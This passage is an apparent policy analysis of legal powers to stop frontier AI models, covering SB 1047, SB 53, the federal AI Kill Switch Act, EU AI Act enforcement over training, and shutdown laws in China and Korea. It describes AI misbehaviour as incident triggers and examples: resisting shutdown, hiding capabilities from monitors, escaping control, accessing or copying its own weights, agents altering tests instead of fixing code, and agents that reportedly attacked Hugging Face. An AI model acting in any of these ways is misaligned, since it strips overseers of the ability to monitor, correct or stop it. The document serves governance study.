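Stopping a model can also do harm, for instance if a hospital or an electricity company relies on it. The bill therefore required developers carrying out a full shutdown to consider, as appropriate, the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. It did not specify how to weigh that risk against the danger of leaving the model on.

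No official could have ordered a shutdown under SB 1047. The bill left the developer to set the conditions for one in a written safety protocol, which the developer had to publish with sensitive parts removed and show in full to the state's attorney general on request. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved regulations on computing thresholds and audits, but it would have had no power over any particular model.

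The attorney general could sue a developer that broke the law. If the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for a later violation. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also ask a judge for an injunction, which might have stopped a training run that lacked an off-switch.

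A judge could also have ended some internal use. If a model posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or comparable harm, the developer could not have released it, and could have used it internally only for training, evaluation and complying with the law. But training such a model would have remained legal as long as the developer took reasonable care, so the attorney general could not have stopped that training just because the model looked dangerous.

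### Copies outside the developer's control

Companies that publish their model weights cannot turn off copies that other people have downloaded, so critics feared that a duty to be able to shut down every copy would amount to a ban on publishing weights. The bill's final text addressed this objection by limiting the duty to models and derivatives under the developer's control. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) likewise described a duty to be able to turn off models that companies "directly control".

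The final bill also specified who was responsible for a modified copy. The blogger thezvi explains in *Guide to SB 1047* that the original developer remained responsible for versions that other people fine-tuned with less than $10 million of computing. Anyone who spent more than that, and passed the threshold for operations, became the developer of a new covered model and needed an off-switch for it. Meta, for example, would not have been responsible for a version of one of its open models that a rival had rebuilt at great expense. If a small company had made a cheap adaptation, Meta would have had to take reasonable care to prevent serious harm, but would not have had to recall the copy.

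This compromise protected open release, but a full shutdown would have left downloaded copies running. The duty on cluster operators might have covered a few of them, because an operator had to be able to cut off a very large customer's models, whoever had made them. It would not have covered copies on people's own machines.

Another amendment made the duty stricter. An earlier version of the bill exempted a developer that determined its model had no hazardous capability and was not close to having one. A California State Assembly committee analysis proposed removing that exemption, and the final bill did not contain it.

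### The governor's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly that the bill singled out models by size and cost. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether it was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

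Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. In the message, he did not object to shutdown capability itself.

His complaint about size has some merit, but an earlier draft had partly addressed it. The version that a California State Senate committee analysed in spring 2024 also covered any model that could be expected to perform about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations. The final bill instead used a $100 million cost test, which spared smaller companies but left out cheaper models with the same abilities.

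The complaint about basic functions is less convincing against a shutdown requirement. The same model, on the same servers, may help one customer with homework and run powerful agents for another, so its developer can use one shutdown system for both.

### What the states enacted instead

Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, a year after the veto. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmaker Pushes AI Firms to Release Safety Policies* (2025) described the proposal as requiring AI firms to publish safety protocols and report critical safety incidents. The law kept those parts of SB 1047, along with protection for whistleblowers. It dropped the requirement for a shutdown capability, the duties on computing clusters, the yearly outside audits and the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk.

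New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect on 1 January 2027, also rely on published safety plans and incident reports. Illinois also brought back SB 1047's requirement for yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, and is the first state to require them, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor might find that a company has no reliable way to stop its model, but that would not give the state authority to stop the model.

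California and New York both require a report when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls and this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Behaviour during a test designed to provoke it is exempt. Neither law lets officials interrupt the model, as Perez notes, so they would have to find that power in another statute.

SB 53 gives some legal force to developers' own promises. A large developer that breaks its published safety framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Some companies have promised to stop development in certain circumstances. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, commits the company to "halt further development" of a model that reaches its Critical risk level until the company has specified strong enough safeguards.

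It is unclear what such a promise requires in practice. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. By Perez's account, the company paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model to isolated test environments, but development continued. If a company made the same promise in its framework under SB 53, a court would have to decide what "halt" meant before it could impose a fine, and the fine would be tiny compared with the cost of stopping a large training run.

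### Who the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917 in the U.S. House of Representatives, combines a duty to maintain an off-switch with a power to order its use. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Perez calls it the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation.

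Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, argued that the June export order against Anthropic showed why a law requiring a shutdown capability was necessary. Lieu wrote that officials had used "a blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies", with no defined risk thresholds and no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown.

The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It applies only to companies that run such a system, offer it to others through an online service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting their affiliates' revenue. Personal, academic and other non-commercial use is exempt.

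The revenue condition may exclude new models at first. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so it earned nothing from that model in 2025. If a court counted revenue separately for each model, the newest and most capable systems would fall outside the law until at least the January after their release. The condition would work much better if it counted a company's combined revenue from all its covered models.

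The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that would run the scheme, could probably fix this. The bill directs it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems by rule within 90 days and every year after that. Unlike the Energy Department under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, CISA would not need Congress to approve a new definition.

Companies that only publish weights may also escape the requirement, because a download is not obviously an online service. Lieu has focused on companies that keep their weights private. In an August CNBC interview, posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu as *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), he said the bill was urgent because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies.

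### What companies would have to build

CISA would have 90 days to write rules requiring covered companies to maintain the ability to stop inference, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. Companies would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it.

When writing the rules, CISA would also have to consider milder measures a company could take, such as slowing the model down, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving a customer that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. It would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

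The text is looser than Lieu's description of the approach as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do". An order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, but officials do not have to try a milder measure before ordering a shutdown.

The bill also does not count a technical defect in an off-switch as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A developer whose off-switch failed during an emergency could therefore avoid a fine by repairing it the following week. Regular drills would reveal such defects sooner. The bill does not mention drills, but CISA might be able to require them in its rules.

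### What would count as an incident

DHS could issue an order only after determining that a covered incident had occurred. It would have to consult the Commerce Department and the director of national intelligence, but it would not need their consent or a judge's. The bill lists four kinds of incident, all of which must take place outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
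- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system escapes control, meaning that it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting unauthorized access to its weights.

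Of these, only the one about deaths and damage requires any harm. AI agents already take shortcuts that nobody intended, such as altering a software test instead of fixing the program. Under a literal reading, even that might count as pursuing an unintended goal. Officials who looked hard enough could probably find a covered incident for most frontier models, and the main limit on these officials would be the requirement of proportionality.

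Yet the same officials could not act on a clear warning, such as tests showing that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because no incident would have occurred. If spies stole the weights, that would not trigger the power either, although SB 1047 treated such theft as a reportable incident.

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, overstated the power to issue orders when he praised the bill for letting the government act if a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill mentions a credible risk only among the things CISA should consider when deciding what companies must be able to do.

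The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), includes Carson's comment and presents the bill as an answer to both the Anthropic and the OpenAI episodes. The bill fits neither episode very well. If the Amazon researchers whose report led to the export order found the bypass through structured testing, the bypass would not count as an incident under the bill, and DHS would have needed evidence that something similar had happened in ordinary use.

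OpenAI's agents were also being tested, and one of the two models was unreleased. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. DHS could reasonably argue that agents that have broken out onto the internet are no longer being red-teamed, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could reply that the test was still going on. Congress could settle this by ending the exclusion as soon as a system affects anyone outside the test.

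### From the order to the courtroom

Suppose that at noon on a Monday, DHS orders a company to shut down a model. The company has until noon on Wednesday, 48 hours later, to petition the department to reconsider. Filing does not suspend the order. If the company uses the full 48 hours, the department has until the following Monday to decide, and not responding counts as a refusal. The model could therefore be off for a week before DHS finishes its review.

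The company would also have 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review the order. The bill does not expressly require the company to petition DHS first, and it does not bar the court from suspending the order during its review. Export decisions are exempt from ordinary judicial review, but the bill does not exempt these orders, so the company could probably argue that the evidence did not support the order.

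While the order was in force, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the automatic records of what the system did). It would also have to notify users as far as practicable and confirm to DHS that it had complied. CISA would check this through audits, inspections or other technical evidence. DHS would have to report the incident and the order to Congress.

Because the company must keep the weights, the order would interrupt a model without destroying it. But the bill sets no expiry date for orders and no conditions for turning the model back on.

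Fines could reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations of the law and $20 million a day for violating its emergency provisions, including a shutdown order. At that maximum, fines on a company that only just met the revenue threshold would reach $500 million, a full year's revenue from the technology, in 25 days. DHS would have to give notice and offer a hearing before imposing a fine, so the company would not have to pay at once, but the attorney general could meanwhile ask a federal judge to enforce the order.

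### Would it cover a model in training?

None of the four actions in the AI Kill Switch Act mentions training, which was the first item in SB 1047's definition of a full shutdown. A company might sell one model while training a stronger one that no customer has used. If the new model got unauthorized access to its own weights during an ordinary training exercise, that would be a covered incident, provided the law applied to the model at all.

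The size test might exclude the model at first. If the company had used only $60 million worth of computing on it so far, the model would be under the $100 million threshold, even if the finished run would cost twice that amount.

A larger problem is that the company has not offered the new model to anyone or earned anything from it. The bill applies to a company that sells "such technology", which is ambiguous. If the phrase means frontier systems in general, revenue from the older model brings the company under the law, and DHS could also act on the new model. If it means each system separately, the law does not cover the new model until its release.

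The narrower reading, that the bill covers only systems a company offers to others, seems more likely. The bill's scheme is titled a "deployment-corrections framework", and in their announcement the sponsors refer to cases where "a deployed AI model goes rogue". Broadband Breakfast also reads the bill this way.

Even under the broader reading, DHS would need authority to stop the training itself. It could argue that an order that "may include" the four listed actions may also include others. It could also order a developer to stop inference, which would interrupt some training. In the later stages of training, developers today often have a model attempt tasks, grade its answers and adjust the weights accordingly, and the model has to run to produce those answers. Earlier training, in which a model learns from stored text, could probably continue.

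A judge might accept these arguments in an emergency, but a developer would have good reasons to resist them. Congress could remove most of the doubt by adding training to the list and covering systems that a company uses only internally.

Congress could also adopt the duty SB 1047 placed on operators of computing clusters. Perez objects that the federal bill does not cover the servers that run a system or the hardware and power supply they depend on. A cloud company might be covered if it sells access to a frontier model itself, but otherwise DHS could not order it to cut off a developer that had lost control of its system.

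### The bill's prospects

The bill has support from groups that want stronger AI regulation, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, ControlAI and the Alliance for Secure AI. Its sponsors also cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters favoured requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. As the sponsors describe it, the question was about the companies' duty to have that capability, so the result is weaker evidence of support for letting DHS order a shutdown.

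The power to shut down American models may worry other countries that use them. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) mentions a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked diplomats to push back against talk of a "kill switch" on American technology. That would be harder to do if Congress passed a law with that name.

The bill contains no clause overriding state laws on AI safety, so California could still require developers to be able to stop a training run, as SB 1047 would have done. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from adding obligations on transparency, audits and incident reports, but a November summary from Trahan's office proposes keeping state laws that better protect the public.

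In late November the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu told Bloomberg Government on 9 November that Congress could pass the bill in the lame duck session, before newly elected members take their seats. Otherwise it will lapse on 3 January. House Democrats, who will control the chamber in the new Congress, have since elected Lieu caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, so he would be better placed to promote a new version.

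## Can the EU AI Act stop a model that is still being trained?

The European Union already has a power much like the one the AI Kill Switch Act would create. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to make a developer take a frontier model off the European market. The power comes from the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. It is less clear whether the Commission could stop a training run, because some provisions suggest that it could, others suggest that it could not, and the EU courts have had little chance to interpret them.

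The relevant rules cover what the Act calls general-purpose AI models. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. That threshold is a tenth of the one in SB 1047 and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. The Commission alone enforces these rules, through its AI Office, so a developer deals with one regulator rather than 27 national ones.

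### What the Commission can order

| Article | What the Commission can do | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and other information | A need to check whether the developer is complying |
| 92 | Test the model, or have independent experts test it | Too little information from the developer, or a systemic risk to investigate |
| 93 | Request compliance, risk mitigation, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | The measure is "necessary and appropriate"; for mitigation, also an evaluation that raised serious and substantiated concern |
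| 101 | Impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher | An infringement, or a refusal to comply with one of the requests above |

The Commission can fine a developer that refuses a request under Article 93, so in practice the request is an order. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the developer's annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with revenue of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million.

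A restriction might limit who can use a model. Withdrawal ends its supply, while a recall also takes it away from customers who already have it. Article 93 sets no special condition for these three measures, but the Commission can request mitigation only after it has evaluated the model under Article 92. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, requests for compliance cover the duties in Articles 53 and 54, which concern documentation, copyright and legal representation. The systemic-risk duties are in Article 55, so the Commission would normally have to enforce them through a mitigation request or a fine.

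The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it asks for access to a model or requests a measure. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk during talks about a possible measure, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. A developer could offer to pause training, and this might be the easiest way to get a binding pause under the Act, because a company that had volunteered to pause would have trouble arguing later that the Commission had no right to impose it.

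The developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) says that models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. It adds that the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments the EU adopted this summer, did not affect the Commission's new powers over general-purpose models. The Omnibus mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, including the requirement for a stop button or something similar. Most of those rules will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI in certain regulated products from August 2028, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

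The AI Act has little enforcement record so far. During the first year, the AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. It planned to continue and possibly intensify these after August, and to use its formal powers if they were not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. In January 2026 the Commission opened a case against X under a different law, the Digital Services Act, after manipulated sexual images linked to X's Grok tool appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). That case concerned a product already in public use, so it does not show how the EU would treat a model still in training.

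### Does the Act apply before release?

The AI Act grew out of EU product-safety law, and most of its duties depend on "placing on the market", meaning the first supply of a model in the EU. Restriction, withdrawal and recall are designed for a model that customers have or are about to get.

Article 2(8) is a bigger obstacle for the Commission. It exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Apollo Research, an organization that studies the risks of advanced AI, reads this as exempting both the main training run and later training that refines the model, as long as nobody has deployed it. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer could therefore argue that an unfinished model is not a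 general-purpose model, and that the Commission has no right even to test it.

But at least one duty clearly starts before release. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the 10^25 threshold. Because companies book their computing long in advance, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) ask developers to estimate the total before the main run begins, and to notify the Commission if the estimate is over the threshold. The estimate for a frontier model will always be over it. This duty would make little sense if the Act did not apply to models in training.

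The systemic-risk duties also seem to apply during training. Article 55 requires developers to assess and mitigate risks that may come from a model's development, sale or use. A recital, an explanatory paragraph at the start of an EU law, extends this work to the model's entire life cycle. In its guidelines, the Commission treats the life cycle as beginning at the start of the large pre-training run, when a model acquires its general abilities, and expects continuous risk assessment from then on.

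The Commission could combine these provisions with its power to request mitigation, which the Act does not limit to models on the market. If a developer were training a dangerous model in a poorly secured data centre, pausing the run until it had fixed the security would count as mitigation in the ordinary sense.

Both sets of provisions can apply without giving the Commission a power to halt training. A developer that intends to sell a model in Europe would have to notify the Commission and manage the risks during training. If it failed to, the Commission could fine it or keep the finished model off the market, but could not interrupt training. This is probably the better reading, because Article 2(8) is an express exemption, while the Commission would have to infer a power to halt training from general words about risk. The guidelines state that they do not bind developers and that only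 the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### A new model in Texas

Suppose an American company has sold model A in Europe since January 2026. In November it prepares to train model B in Texas with 4 × 10^26 operations, forty times the EU threshold, and plans to release it in Europe the following summer. Under the guidelines it must notify the Commission before training starts, or within two weeks of estimating the training compute. Two months into the run, tests show that B tries to copy its own weights to outside computers. The Commission asks for a pause, and the company refuses.

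The Commission could formally request mitigation, but it would first have to evaluate B under Article 92, and the company would probably contest that too. Even if the Commission were right about the law, it could not switch off machines in Texas. It would have to rely on fines and on the company's wish to keep selling in Europe.

The Commission could try restricting model A instead. EU courts can annul a decision for misuse of powers, which includes using a power for a purpose other than the one the law gave it for. If A was safe and the Commission restricted it only to make the company stop training B, a court could annul the restriction on that ground. The Commission would have a much better case if the two models shared a weakness, for instance if the company kept both sets of weights on the same poorly protected servers. The Commission could also warn the company that it would keep B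 off the European market. That would be lawful and might persuade a company that depends on European customers, but the company could continue training.

The answer might change if the company made B by training A further. Under the guidelines, everything a developer builds on one large pre-training run, even after release, counts as the same model. The exemption for development before release would give the company much less protection, since A is already on sale. The Commission could describe an order to stop the extra training as a way to reduce a risk from a model already on the market. A company could avoid this by starting a new pre-training run, though that would be expensive.

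The company could also decide not to sell B in Europe. Under the guidelines, developers are expected to give notice of models they train "with a view to" placing them on the EU market. OpenAI could therefore have argued that the Act did not cover the prototype involved in the attack on Hugging Face, unless OpenAI's own use of the model made the Act apply.

### Use inside the company

A developer can place a model on the EU market without selling it. One example in the guidelines is a model used for internal processes that are essential to a product or service offered to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. An unreleased model that runs the safety checks on a company's public chatbot might well fit that description.

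The Act's recitals exempt models used for purely internal processes. But the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of official questions and answers. The models most likely to be dangerous inside a company therefore do not qualify for the exemption.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, calls the coverage of internal use an open question but finds several routes to it. The most persuasive relies on the fact that staff usually use a model inside an AI system, such as a coding agent with access to files and tools. A company puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU, and a recital treats a model that the company has built into such a system as placed on the market. If engineers in a Paris office began using an agent based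 on model B, the Act could therefore apply to B months before any customer saw it. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 available internally for about six months before releasing it.

The company's obvious reply is that its staff are doing research, since Article 2(6) exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. The Act does not define this phrase, so Pistillo uses the EU's chemicals regulation as a guide, which separates small experiments under controlled conditions from work to develop a product. By that comparison, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the failure, but not an agent that helps to build the next commercial model. The analogy is reasonable, but a judge could reject it, and the EU's data protection law treats scientific research more broadly, including privately funded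 work.

A company might also avoid the Act by keeping its European staff away from model B, much as the June export order would have kept foreign staff away from Anthropic's models. Pistillo suggests that the Act might still apply if staff in the EU used the output, such as research results produced by an AI system in Texas. The provision on output mentions only AI systems, so the Commission would have to take a further step to apply the Act to the underlying model.

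If Pistillo is right about internal use, the Act could begin to cover a training run before it ended. Developers often give staff early versions of a model while they continue to train it. Once the Paris engineers started using an early version of B, the company would arguably have placed B on the market, and under the Commission's guidelines the rest of the training would belong to the same model. The Commission would then have its strongest argument for a pause, though a court could still reject either of the two readings the argument depends on.

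### The Code of Practice

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote with the Commission's support, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the Act. According to the Commission, most of the relevant developers have signed it. Meta declined in July 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

That chapter does mention development. As Pistillo points out, its signatories promise to "only proceed with the development", release or use of a model if they judge its systemic risks to be acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, they must take measures before going on, which may include adding safeguards, assessing the risks again, and restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model or keeping it off the market.

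A signatory that kept this promise would have to stop a training run that had become too dangerous. But the company decides what risk is acceptable, under criteria it writes in advance. If it honestly concluded that the risk was tolerable, the Commission would have to show that the assessment was so poor that it violated the Act. The Code cannot give the Commission powers the Act does not contain. The Code would probably be most useful in the dialogues, where officials can hold a company to its own criteria.

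Under the guidelines, the Commission will concentrate on whether signatories follow the Code, and it may count their commitments in their favour when setting a fine. Developers that have not signed should expect more requests for information and for access to their models. The Commission can also approve a code by a formal act that gives it general validity across the EU. That could make it harder for a company to avoid the commitment on development by refusing to sign, but the exemption in Article 2(8) would still apply.

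### Emergency measures

The Commission can act faster under procedural rules it adopted on 20 July 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) lets the Commission order interim measures if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. The measures can include keeping a model off the market, and the Commission can impose them before it opens proceedings for a fine. In those proceedings, the developer gets at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings.

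The same regulation lets the Commission's evaluators ask for access to a model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, and for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can also require the company to turn off logging so that it cannot watch how they test the model.

An interim order might apply to a model still in training, because a developer can break the Act before release. If the company in Texas had hidden model B from the Commission, its failure to notify would be an infringement. The list of possible interim measures is open-ended, but the procedural rules are in an implementing regulation, which cannot widen the Act itself. If a judge thought Article 2(8) protected training, they would not let the Commission use those rules to stop it.

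The whole emergency power may be open to challenge for a similar reason. The Act's own articles on general-purpose models do not mention interim measures. They require the Commission to write rules on evaluations and on the procedure for fines, and a developer could argue that neither task includes creating a power to ban a product. The Commission has a reasonable answer in *Camera Care* (1980), where the Court of Justice let it take interim measures in competition cases, although the regulation then in force did not provide for them, because its final decisions might otherwise come too late. Enforcing an interim order could still be difficult. As adopted in 2024, the Act lists refusing an Article 93 request as grounds for a fine, but not disobeying an interim order, so the Commission might have to base the fine on the original infringement.

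### Review by the EU courts

A developer has two months to ask the General Court in Luxembourg to annul a Commission decision, and can appeal that court's ruling to the Court of Justice on points of law. It cannot challenge an invitation to a dialogue, because the invitation has no legal effect, but it could probably challenge an Article 93 request, because the Commission can fine it for refusing.

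EU judges usually give the Commission some discretion on complex technical questions, such as how dangerous a model is, but they decide for themselves what a law means. Whether the Act covers training is a question of law, so the Commission's guidelines would matter little if the judges disagreed with them. The judges would also ask whether the measure was proportionate. A two-month pause might fail that test if better security could have dealt with the risk in a week. If the Commission has imposed a fine, the court can cancel, reduce or increase it.

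As in the United States, filing a lawsuit does not suspend the decision. The developer has to apply separately to the president of the General Court for interim relief. The test is similar to the American one for a preliminary injunction, except that the developer needs only a plausible case, not one it will probably win. Financial loss normally counts as irreparable harm only if it threatens the company's survival, because a court could otherwise order compensation later. A frontier developer would do better to argue that competitors would overtake it during the pause and that no payment could restore its lead.

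The president can act quickly. On 3 July 2001 the Commission ordered IMS Health, an American company that sold data on German drug sales, to license its copyrighted map of sales areas to competitors while a competition case continued. The president provisionally suspended the order on 10 August, and in October extended the suspension until final judgment.

In September 2023, Amazon obtained a suspension of its duty under the EU's Digital Services Act to publish a database of advertisements. The Court of Justice overturned the suspension in March 2024. The court accepted that Amazon would probably suffer serious and irreparable harm, but gave more weight to the public interest in applying the law without a delay that might last years. The Commission could make the same argument about a dangerous model already on the market. To defend an order against a training run, it would first have to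 persuade the president that Article 2(8) did not plainly exempt the run.

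## What powers to stop AI systems exist in China, Korea, Vietnam and the United Kingdom?

Perez examined forty instruments, including statutes, treaties, technical standards and companies' own safety policies, and found that seven contain a binding requirement to stop something. Perez counted an instrument if it gave a public authority power to order a halt, obliged a company to carry one out, or required developers to build in the means to halt. China and Korea have two each and Vietnam has one. The other two are the EU AI Act and a California law that requires a company to revoke a customer's licence if the customer alters a model so that it can no longer label its output.

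The ratio makes such powers look rarer than they are. About ten of the forty have no legal force, and thirteen are American state laws on companion chatbots that address much the same problem. Perez also left out general laws, such as emergency statutes, that officials could use against an AI company. But it matters more here that none of the seven targets the development of a model, as only company policies and voluntary commitments do.

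### What stopped AI systems in practice

Perez's incident study also shows who has stopped harmful AI systems. It uses the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, as it stood in May 2026. The system was stopped in 241 of the 1,213 cases. Government agencies ordered 58 of these stops and courts ordered 41, together about two-fifths of the total. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, platforms or cloud providers cut off another 34, and an automatic cutoff worked in only 32. The most consequential stop was the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, after flight-control software had contributed to two crashes.

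In 340 of the other 972 cases, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible in principle, but legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126.

These numbers are less reliable than they look. The two language models that classified the incidents agreed only 60 percent of the time on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez's rules also treated deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, although nobody can screen for them reliably either. Giving that problem more weight would reclassify many cases as technical. Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. The data end before the June export order and the attack on Hugging Face, so they omit the two best-known stops of frontier models.

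### Who may order what

| Law | Who can act | Trigger | Does it reach training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Internet regulator and other departments | The company refuses to correct a violation, or the circumstances are serious | No, only public services |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization (2020) | Head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | Unclear |
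| Korea, AI Framework Act (2026) | Science minister | An investigation finds a violation | Perhaps, if the violation concerns training |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence (2026) | Competent state agency | A serious incident | Unclear |
| UK, Civil Contingencies Act (2004) | The King on ministers' advice, or a senior minister if there is no time | An emergency that other laws cannot handle | Yes |
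| UK, National Security and Investment Act (2021) | A cabinet minister | Someone gains control of a company or asset | Only through conditions on the deal |

### China

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued the 2023 measures with six other departments. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, and correct the problem, for instance by retraining the model. If a provider breaks the rules, officials usually begin with a warning, public criticism or an order to fix the violation within a set period. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses to comply, or immediately if the circumstances are serious.

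A second set of measures, for AI services that imitate human companions, took effect in July 2026. A provider that finds a major security threat must limit or stop the service and keep the records. Fines reach only 200,000 yuan (roughly $28,000), so the power to close the service is by far the more serious threat. Perez says both sets of rules were built to control information, which explains why they cover services rather than the underlying models. The 2023 measures exempt companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory in Hangzhou could therefore train a dangerous model and use it internally, and the regulator would have no grounds to intervene under the 2023 measures.

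Chinese officials may be able to stop frontier AI development because they have a good deal of discretion outside the AI rules, and companies seldom resist. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and other large companies to stop testing and ordering one of Nvidia's chips. No published rule prohibited companies from buying the chip.

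Video games show how this discretion can affect a whole industry. In China, a publisher needs a government licence for a game before it can charge players. At the end of March 2018, while the Communist Party's propaganda department was taking over responsibility for games, regulators stopped issuing licences. They didn't announce the freeze at the time or give a date for resuming. Tencent, the largest publisher, could offer a popular mobile version of the shooting game *PUBG* but could not charge for it. Growth in the Chinese games market fell from about 23 percent in 2017 to 5 percent in 2018. Approvals resumed that December with a first batch of 80 titles, none of them from Tencent. Regulators froze approvals again from July 2021 to April 2022.

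China's 2018 freeze on new game approvals took effect at once, required little of officials, and gave companies no order to challenge. China could do the same to AI by no longer accepting the security assessments and filings that public AI services need. But existing games stayed on sale during the freeze and studios kept developing new ones, so a similar freeze on AI would delay new releases without stopping training. To stop training, officials would have to instruct developers or the companies that supply their computing power. They very probably could, but the instruction might never become public, and foreign governments would have trouble confirming compliance.

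### Korea

Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has provided for "emergency shutdown" since 2020. The head of any central government agency may ask anyone who develops, uses or provides intelligent information technology to activate a shutdown if it is necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. This is one of very few triggers in Perez's survey that do not depend on the company's own judgment or on proof that it broke a rule.

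The provision is weak because nobody has to install the switch. The science minister may publish details of how an emergency shutdown should work and recommend that companies adopt it, but cannot require them to do so under this provision. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the central government, with no agency in charge, could meet a real emergency. The Act covers people who develop the technology, and the minister's notice may deal with shutting down its "operation", so an official could argue that this includes a training run. A developer could reply that the provision is about systems in use, and that an unfinished model poses no imminent threat to anyone's life.

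South Korea's AI Framework Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) describes it as the first AI law covering all sectors that any country fully implemented. The Act requires developers of the largest models to manage risk throughout a system's life cycle. If an investigation finds that a company has violated the Act, the science minister can order it to cease or correct the violation. Such an order might conceivably affect training if the company had ignored a risk that arose during training, but the company could often comply by improving its safeguards while the run continued.

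The government has also made the power hard to use quickly. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* reports that officials will investigate only in exceptional cases involving deaths, human rights violations or damage to the nation, and will impose no fines for at least a year. Since the minister's order depends on an investigation, it would normally come after the harm. The law firm BKL puts the maximum fine for ignoring an order at 30 million won, around $20,000. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argued that the draft decree implementing the Act favored industrial promotion so heavily that the regulatory functions were largely symbolic. That harsh judgment seems about right for the power to halt AI systems.

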